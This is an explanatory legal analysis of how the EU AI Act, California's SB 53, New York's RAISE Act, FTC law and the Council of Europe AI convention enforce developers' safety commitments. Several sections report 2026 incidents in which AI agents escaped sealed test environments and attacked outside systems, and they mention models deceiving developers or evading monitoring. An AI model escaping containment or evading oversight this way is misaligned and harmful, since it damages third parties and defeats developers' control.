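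These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties, including by fining developers, until August 2026. Austin would have called such duties little more than advice during that first year, but in Hart's view they were already obligations. The Commission treated them as obligations by collecting information from companies and discussing with them how to improve their risk assessments.

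The first major amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in the summer of 2026. It did not change the articles on providers' basic duties or on fines, according to the Commission's edition of the Act, which marks every amended passage.

### Who wrote the Code and what it asks for

The AI Act's obligation to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is imprecise, so the Code of Practice supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others, according to a Commission announcement republished by Portugal Global. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and a delay of about two months.

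The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Each signatory writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before releasing a model, the signatory must analyse at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then judges the risks against criteria it set in advance, and may continue developing or selling the model only if it finds them acceptable.

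The signatory reports its reasoning on each model to the AI Office. It must normally bring in outside evaluators too, and protect the model's weights from theft. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving the signatory's model.

The Seoul commitments contain a similar promise to stop when risks are too high. They also share the Code's main weakness, that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. But under the Code, the AI Office sees each company's criteria and can press the company to tighten lax ones.

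### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that about 26 companies signed the Code at first. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) now lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include Meta or any of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

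Meta announced before the signing that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the Code's stated purpose is to give guidance on existing duties, not to add new ones. Kaplan has a point about the detail, since the Act does not mention the Code's five-day deadline. But a company that dislikes the detail can decline to sign, as Meta did, and comply with the Act in some other way.

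### What signing changes

Signing the Code affects how a company can prove that it has met its existing legal duties, but it adds no new ones.

Under the Act, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The rule appears in Article 53 for the basic duties and in Article 55 for systemic risk, as quoted in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for everything.

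Suppose two developers each release a powerful new model in the EU without testing how much it could help someone build a biological weapon, and only one has signed the Code. The Commission could pursue both under Article 55 for failing to assess a systemic risk. It could not fine the signatory merely for breaking the Code, because the Act does not make that a ground for a fine. But the signatory would have lost its main evidence of compliance, and the other developer would have to explain how else it had assessed the risk. A developer that refused to sign but tested its model thoroughly by its own method would have done nothing wrong.

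Signing has practical advantages. The European Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025), so they know in advance what its officials will look for. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, which will presumably help companies that kept them.

The Code gives companies less protection than a harmonised standard would. Under the Act, a company that meets a harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities must treat it as compliant on the points the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies that follow the Code get no such presumption, so a signatory could follow every measure and still have to answer questions about a danger the Code does not cover.

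Like the Seoul commitments, the Code is voluntary, but a company that abandons it must still comply with the Act. The Act also takes the final judgement away from the company, whereas California's law relies more on what a company promises in its own framework.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from providers. It can fine a provider that ignores a request, or that intentionally or negligently gives a misleading answer, even if the provider has broken no other rule.

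The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. In July 2026 it adopted detailed rules for these evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Evaluators may ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which prevents it from studying the tests and training its next model to pass them.

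If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also require a company to restrict sales of a model, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. Officials may talk to the company first, and if it offers a remedy they find sufficient, the Commission can issue a formal decision that makes this voluntary offer a legal duty.

*Article 101* in the Commission's edition sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, though that might still be less than it would gain from breaking the rules. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

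The European Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases that talks cannot settle. It may also lack the staff to use those powers often. Agence Europe reported that, before the powers took effect, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

### Safeguards for companies

The Act doesn't require the Commission to make compliance worthwhile for developers, but it gives them considerable protection against arbitrary enforcement.

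Before it fines a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can see the documents behind the findings, with other firms' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the evidence unredacted, if they agree not to pass it on. The company can also object if an expert who evaluates its model is not independent. The Commission generally has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, but the Commission must impose the fine within ten years unless a court case suspends the time limit.

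A company can then appeal the fine to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission can order interim measures before any of this happens, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. The Act also gives providers the procedural rights in an older EU law on product safety (Springlex, 2024). Under that law, if the matter is too urgent for an authority to hear a company before acting, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

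These safeguards meet most of Fuller's demands. Legislators published the rules in advance, and a company can contest how officials apply them. The duty to reduce systemic risk is less clear than Fuller would have liked, but the Code helps companies understand what officials expect.

### The first inquiries

The Commission faced its first serious test almost immediately. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Faegre Drinker (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. Anthropic then revealed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were talking to both companies by 31 July.

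OpenAI had told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but it had not reported an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the EU authorities acknowledged that the Act had required a report. This means the authorities already believed that the Act could apply to a test that went wrong. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, agrees that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but warns that the duty may not cover future incidents.

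Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report, writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

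On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

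### Whether the research exemption covers escaped models

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. OpenAI could say that it was testing its models in its own environment and had not offered the unreleased one to anybody.

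Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He thinks the legislators never imagined such escapes. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market, so applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions.

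An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule but weak evidence that the Act contains one, because the testing exemption in Article 2(8) does not depend on whether anyone outside suffers harm.

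The Commission has better arguments in the Act's text. Article 2(8) says that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real rather than simulated. The companies could answer that the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and that they had planned only a simulation.

Article 55 is harder for them to answer. It requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, as well as from their sale or use (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The Commission told Soares that these duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. On this view, OpenAI's fault would be assessing the risks of its own research badly, and the escape would be evidence that it did. If GPT-5.6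 Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, OpenAI would also struggle to describe the episode as research on a model not yet on the market.

The unreleased model is a harder case. OpenAI's technical report found that it had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume the Act exempts models they keep in-house. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this some support, stating that a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model carries systemic risk. A developer whose staff rely on an unreleased model daily might therefore have put it into service, whereas running the model only in a security test looks much more like research.

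The timing may also help OpenAI. The breach happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained its power to fine, and EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the act. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the poor risk assessment continued after 2 August.

The Commission seems to have a reasonable case over Sol and a weaker one over the unreleased model. The Court of Justice would make the final decision. If it ruled for the companies, developers could run their most dangerous tests largely outside the Act until legislators amended it. Soares quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, as saying that the Commission already has the legal powers it needs but must give the AI Office the resources to use them.

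### The six questions

1. **Source of the duty.** The AI Act is a statute and binds providers directly, whether or not they signed the Code. The Code creates no legal duty of its own.
2. **Precision.** The Act's duties on systemic risk are broad. The Code makes them much more specific, although companies still write their own criteria for acceptable risk. It is unclear how far the Act reaches into testing.
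3. **Who decides.** The Commission decides whether a company has broken the Act, and the Court of Justice can review its decisions.
4. **Consequences.** The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can take a model off the EU market. It had done neither under these rules by early December 2026.
5. **Leaving or rewriting.** A company can give up the Code and still owe every duty in the Act. It can largely escape the Act by keeping its models out of the EU, but only the EU's legislature can rewrite it.
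6. **Protection.** Companies get a hearing, access to the evidence and an appeal to a court. They also get some security against rivals, since the same duties apply to every developer of comparable models on the EU market, but the Act contains no antitrust exemption for developers that agree to delay a model.

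## American laws that can enforce a company's own promises

Under the EU's AI Act, officials judge whether a developer has done enough about safety. Two American laws rely more on what the developer has said. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to write a safety framework and follow it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids businesses from deceiving customers, including about safety.

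### Whom SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

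California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report on each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from a model giving expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

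Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from models they use internally.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Even for a company just over the revenue threshold, one violation would cost at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The section also covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

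### How a company's framework gets legal force

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose the framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every frontier model for how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. SB 53 doesn't require an outside test, but if the company skips the one it promised, it violates the statute by failing to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

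SB 53 makes it harder for a company to avoid enforcement by promising nothing, because it requires the company to publish a framework that addresses ten topics. These include how the company sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. A general promise to act responsibly would not meet this requirement, and failing to publish a compliant framework is itself a violation.

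However, SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The legislature set no threshold, so a developer can choose a very high one and comply by describing it honestly. It can also change the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. A company that dropped a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would only have to publish the change and explain it.

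Enforcing promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. This may be part of the reason OpenAI published a second framework for its legal duties, separate from its Preparedness Framework. A cautious lawyer would put as little in the enforceable document as the law allows and make the more ambitious promises elsewhere. The law can still apply to those other promises, though, because the ban on misleading statements also covers statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

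### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) explains that OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards at that level, in case a model deceived its developers or sabotaged safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

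OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them.

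If courts accepted OpenAI's defence too readily, a company could benefit from writing its own rules unclearly. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might treat a framework the same way. But judges may hesitate to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule, for the reasons Fuller gave. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

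Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. Even so, SB 53 means that OpenAI now has to be ready to defend its interpretation of its framework in court. Before the law took effect in 2026, the company could have answered such a complaint by saying that the framework was its own policy, to interpret as it pleased.

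### Incidents and whistleblowers

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, as the National Law Review explains. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents, but cannot use public records law to obtain developers' reports.

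SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and so does harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026, one of the most serious AI incidents to date, apparently injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report it, unless the deception clause applied.

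The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state could start by requiring developers to report any escape that reaches an outside system, even if it hurts no one.

SB 53 also protects employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Companies may not retaliate against these employees or use contracts to silence them, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves and recover their legal fees if they win. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who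 notices a skipped test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Whether the threshold covers current models

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier. At first sight, SB 53 therefore does not cover some of the models it was written for.

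That depends partly on what the figure includes. SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. If Kaplan's figure leaves out any later training, adding it could put some of the Claude models over the threshold. If the figure already includes all training, the models fall outside the definition, however capable they are.

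Anthropic would probably still be a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far above $500 million and a company qualifies by training, or starting to train, one model above 10²⁶ operations. It would have to publish a framework, but only for its frontier models. It could release a model below that threshold without the report SB 53 requires, even if that model were the most capable in the world. Anthropic already publishes safety reports on its models, but a report on such a model would be voluntary.

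Companies can also make a model more capable without adding to the computing counted toward a legal threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways to do this, including fine-tuning, distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an older one) and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. SB 53 explicitly addresses fine-tuning. It is less clear about distillation, because the developer is arguably training a new model rather than modifying an old one. It does not count the computing a model uses when it answers.

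Outsiders cannot easily check the count either. Kaplan noted that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high, so a regulator who trusted them could have thought SB 53 covered models that it did not. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, but the legislature would have to pass any changes it recommends.

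### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. After amendments in 2026 it closely resembles SB 53, with the same revenue threshold and a similar duty to publish a framework. It is stricter in some respects, since developers have 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 developers did not yet have to comply.

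The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have gone much further by forbidding developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. A court could have found a developer's threshold too lax even if the company had followed its own framework. Hochul and the legislature dropped this ban in the amendments, which left New York, like California, relying largely on standards that companies choose.

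### Deception under federal law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act applies to companies of almost any size and does not require them to promise anything. It forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Under a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- A company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
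- Consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances would be misled.
- The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer's website falsely states that an outside laboratory tested its latest model for biological risks. A reasonable customer would believe the statement, and a drug company choosing between models might well rely on it.

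Most safety pledges are harder to enforce. American courts usually treat a line such as "we hold ourselves to the highest standards" as puffery, a boast that no sensible buyer takes literally. A promise to test models "as appropriate", as in the Seoul commitments, is only slightly easier to enforce, because the FTC would have to establish what the company had promised before it could show that customers were misled.

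Promises about the future raise another difficulty, because a company that openly drops one has not necessarily misled anybody. The company might also argue that a pledge about catastrophic risk was not material, because it mainly protects strangers and few people choose a chatbot on that basis.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can order the company to stop and seek penalties if the company disobeys. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over claims about users' privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating the order. Individuals cannot sue under section 5, but most states have similar laws. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Florida used one in June 2026 to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for marketing ChatGPT as safe.

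### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

At the end of September 2026, news reports said that the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, it reportedly covers safety controls on AI agents, the handling of consumers' data, and incidents in which agents left their test environments. Opening an investigation does not mean the FTC has found that any of the three broke the law.

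Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC can enforce commitments like those in the White House accord, which is partly right. The FTC could easily act against a signatory that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor, but would find it harder to act against one that openly left the accord.

The strength of a voluntary pledge that relies on section 5 also depends heavily on the FTC chair's interest in enforcing it. The current chair, Andrew Ferguson, opposes new AI laws for now but insists that companies answer for their AI agents, which he compares to tools. But he had earlier warned against stretching consumer law to restrain AI, and under his leadership the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose AI could write fake reviews.

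### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing its agents to do so. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint, which relies on a California law that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

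The bar on this defence is in section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, not in SB 53, as Duball says, and SB 53 did not amend that section. To win, LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a related point when he told a Senate subcommittee that the federal hacking statute fits autonomous agents badly because it requires intentional access.

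California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. It claims public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments, but ignored signs that agents had escaped and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

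California wants OpenAI to surrender profits and pay $2,500 per violation, and it wants a court order to stop the harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab faces. Both suits were at an early stage in December 2026.

SB 53 therefore seems to play little part in the most important case so far about a developer's safety promises, even though only Bonta can seek its penalties. One likely reason is that the older laws are easier to use, since the state doesn't have to prove how much computing went into an experimental model or that OpenAI broke a particular line of its published framework. A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. Total penalties could also be larger under the older laws. It takes 400 violations at $2,500 each to equal one maximum penalty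 under SB 53, but California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication as a separate violation, and OpenAI's statements reached a great many people.

### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state law under the US Constitution. A president cannot do so alone, and a federal agency can do so only with authority from Congress. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had already suggested that it might use its powers against those laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected to the FCC's suggestion, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

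A greater threat to SB 53 would be an act of Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Overriding state laws without replacing them with an equally strong federal duty would reduce developers' obligations rather than clarify them. Supporters of preemption reasonably object to making developers follow fifty different sets of rules, and California accepted a version of that argument when it used SB 53 to override its own cities' and counties' rules on catastrophic risk.

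Congress had passed no law overriding SB 53 by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that November's midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. If Congress did override SB 53 without replacing it, a company's framework could become a voluntary commitment again without any change to its text.

Courts could also weaken SB 53. xAI is challenging, partly on free speech grounds, a different California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. A district court refused to suspend that law, and xAI's appeal was pending in July 2026, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). A win for xAI could encourage similar challenges to SB 53's publication duties, though the duty to report incidents confidentially to the state would be easier to defend.

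### The six questions

1. **Source of the duty.** SB 53 is a statute, and it gives legal force to a large developer's published framework. Section 5 is also a statute, but it creates a duty not to deceive, not a duty to keep a pledge.
2. **Precision.** SB 53 is precise about what a company must publish and when. The rules on safety itself are as precise as the company makes them. Under section 5, a specific factual claim is much easier to enforce than a general promise.
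3. **Who decides.** Under SB 53, the Attorney General chooses whether to sue and a court decides. The FTC can bring a case in court or before its own judges, whose decisions a company can eventually appeal to a court.
4. **Consequences.** SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and only against large developers. The FTC normally begins with an order and can seek heavy penalties if the company disobeys it.
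5. **Leaving or rewriting.** A company can rewrite its framework alone if it publishes the change and its reasons. It cannot opt out of SB 53, but it can keep a model outside by training it with fewer operations. Congress could override the whole Act.
6. **Protection.** Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, and SB 53 does not punish a mistaken statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. They get little security against rivals, who must publish frameworks too but may choose weaker ones. Neither law contains an antitrust exemption for developers that agree to slow down.

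## The Council of Europe's convention on AI

California and the EU can each legislate only for companies that do business there. States that want to hold one another to common rules need a treaty. The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU and best known for its human rights court, opened one on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

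The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in negotiating the convention. It is undisputedly a treaty. The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) has formal features that the Paris Declaration lacks, including equally authentic English and French versions and procedures for joining and leaving. Its requirements for AI developers are much less definite than its status as a treaty.

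### From signature to entry into force

A government that signs the convention approves the text but does not yet accept its duties. It accepts them by ratifying, which means depositing a formal document with the Council of Europe's Secretary General, usually after its parliament has agreed. The EU, for example, signed on the first day the convention was open for signature. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026, ministers from the member states approved the decision in April, and the EU ratified on 15 May.

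Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period.

By early December 2026 only two signatories had ratified the convention. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record, listed 21 signatories in late October and one ratification, by the EU. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so only Bosnia and Herzegovina counts towards the three member states required. The convention is therefore not in force, even for the two that have ratified it. If three more signatories ratified before the end of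 December, including at least two member states, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

The way the EU is joining makes the threshold harder to reach. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states that only the EU itself should become a party, because the convention largely covers matters that EU law already governs. The EU's 27 members make up more than half of the Council of Europe, and for now none of them will ratify separately. The ratifications still needed from member states must come from the other 19, of which 15 have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

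Signing a treaty has a small legal effect even before ratification. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. A signatory that passes no AI law would not violate this duty. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 and can end the duty by announcing that it will not ratify.

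### How one duty reaches a developer

Article 16 of the convention requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these measures must require developers to test systems before first making them available. A test of how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon would presumably qualify, since such a weapon threatens the right to life.

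Norway has signed the convention and declared that it will apply the main duties to private companies. If Norway ratifies and the convention enters into force, it would owe the other parties a duty to require testing where appropriate. But the convention addresses Norway, not developers, so a developer that sold an untested model there would break the law only if Norway's parliament had passed a statute requiring the test. Norwegian officials and courts would then handle the violation under Norwegian law.

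Courts in some countries can apply a ratified treaty directly, without a statute, but that would probably make little difference for this convention. Nearly every duty in it begins with "Each Party shall" and calls for "measures", so a judge would have no rule to apply to a company.

### What states may choose for private companies

Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a developer whose model helps a ministry decide welfare claims. For other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's main principles and duties to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration at any time.

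The second option is very wide. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) says that parties do not necessarily need new legislation and may use "administrative and voluntary measures". It also mentions industry agreements that support self-regulation. A government could therefore try to meet its treaty duty by citing a pledge like the White House accord. If a developer then abandoned the pledge, the government would have to find another measure.

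According to the report, a party must do more than acknowledge the risks, and it may not use its choice to reduce its existing human rights obligations. A government that declared "other appropriate measures" and then took none would clearly be in breach, but one that relied on a weak pledge could at least argue that it had complied.

Three signatories had made declarations by late October 2026:

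| Signatory | What it declared about private companies |
|---|---|
| Norway | It will apply the convention's main principles and duties to them |
| EU | It will do the same, by means of the AI Act |
| Ukraine | It will take other appropriate measures |

The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had not made a declaration under Article 3, and they need not do so until they ratify. The United States' choice matters most because most frontier developers are American, and it is still open.

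The EU's declaration gives developers no new duties, since the AI Act already binds them. But once the convention is in force, the EU will owe other parties the protection that it now gives only under its own law, and they could object if EU legislators repealed the parts of the Act that implement the convention. The EU could then change its declaration or leave the convention, but it would have to do so openly.

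### Security, defence and research

The convention excludes national defence altogether. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's work. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, whether an intelligence agency or a private company carries them out. Other international law still applies to these activities. The convention does cover ordinary policing and the civilian uses of a model that also has security uses. It would therefore cover a developer when it sells a model to banks, but possibly not when it sells the same model to a spy agency.

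The third exception is for research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. It does not cover testing "or similar activities" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This wording is easier to apply to the escapes of 2026 than the AI Act's research exemption. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI's security tests were testing in real-world conditions, as the Act defines that term. Under the convention, the exception would depend on whether the tests could interfere with people's rights, and they plausibly could if agents can break out and enter other people's computers.

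### Why the duties are so flexible

Most of the main duties are broad. Parties must ensure "adequate" transparency and oversight, and accountability for harm to human rights. They must promote the reliability of AI systems "as appropriate". The drafters used the phrase "adopt or maintain" throughout so that a state whose existing laws were good enough would not have to pass new ones. The explanatory report adds that the convention creates no new human rights and only applies existing ones to AI.

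The convention is more exact about procedure. Each party must make its declaration, report within two years of joining on what it has done, and give at least one independent body the powers and resources to oversee compliance. It would be much easier for an outsider to tell whether a government had filed its report than whether its transparency rules were adequate.

The negotiators chose broad wording because their legal systems differ and because governments and companies use AI for everything from border control to advertising. The explanatory report assumes that each party is best placed to choose rules that fit its own circumstances, and that strict duties should apply only to risky systems. Broad wording may also last longer in a field that changes quickly. The drafters expected approaches "to develop over time" among parties that do not apply the main duties to companies.

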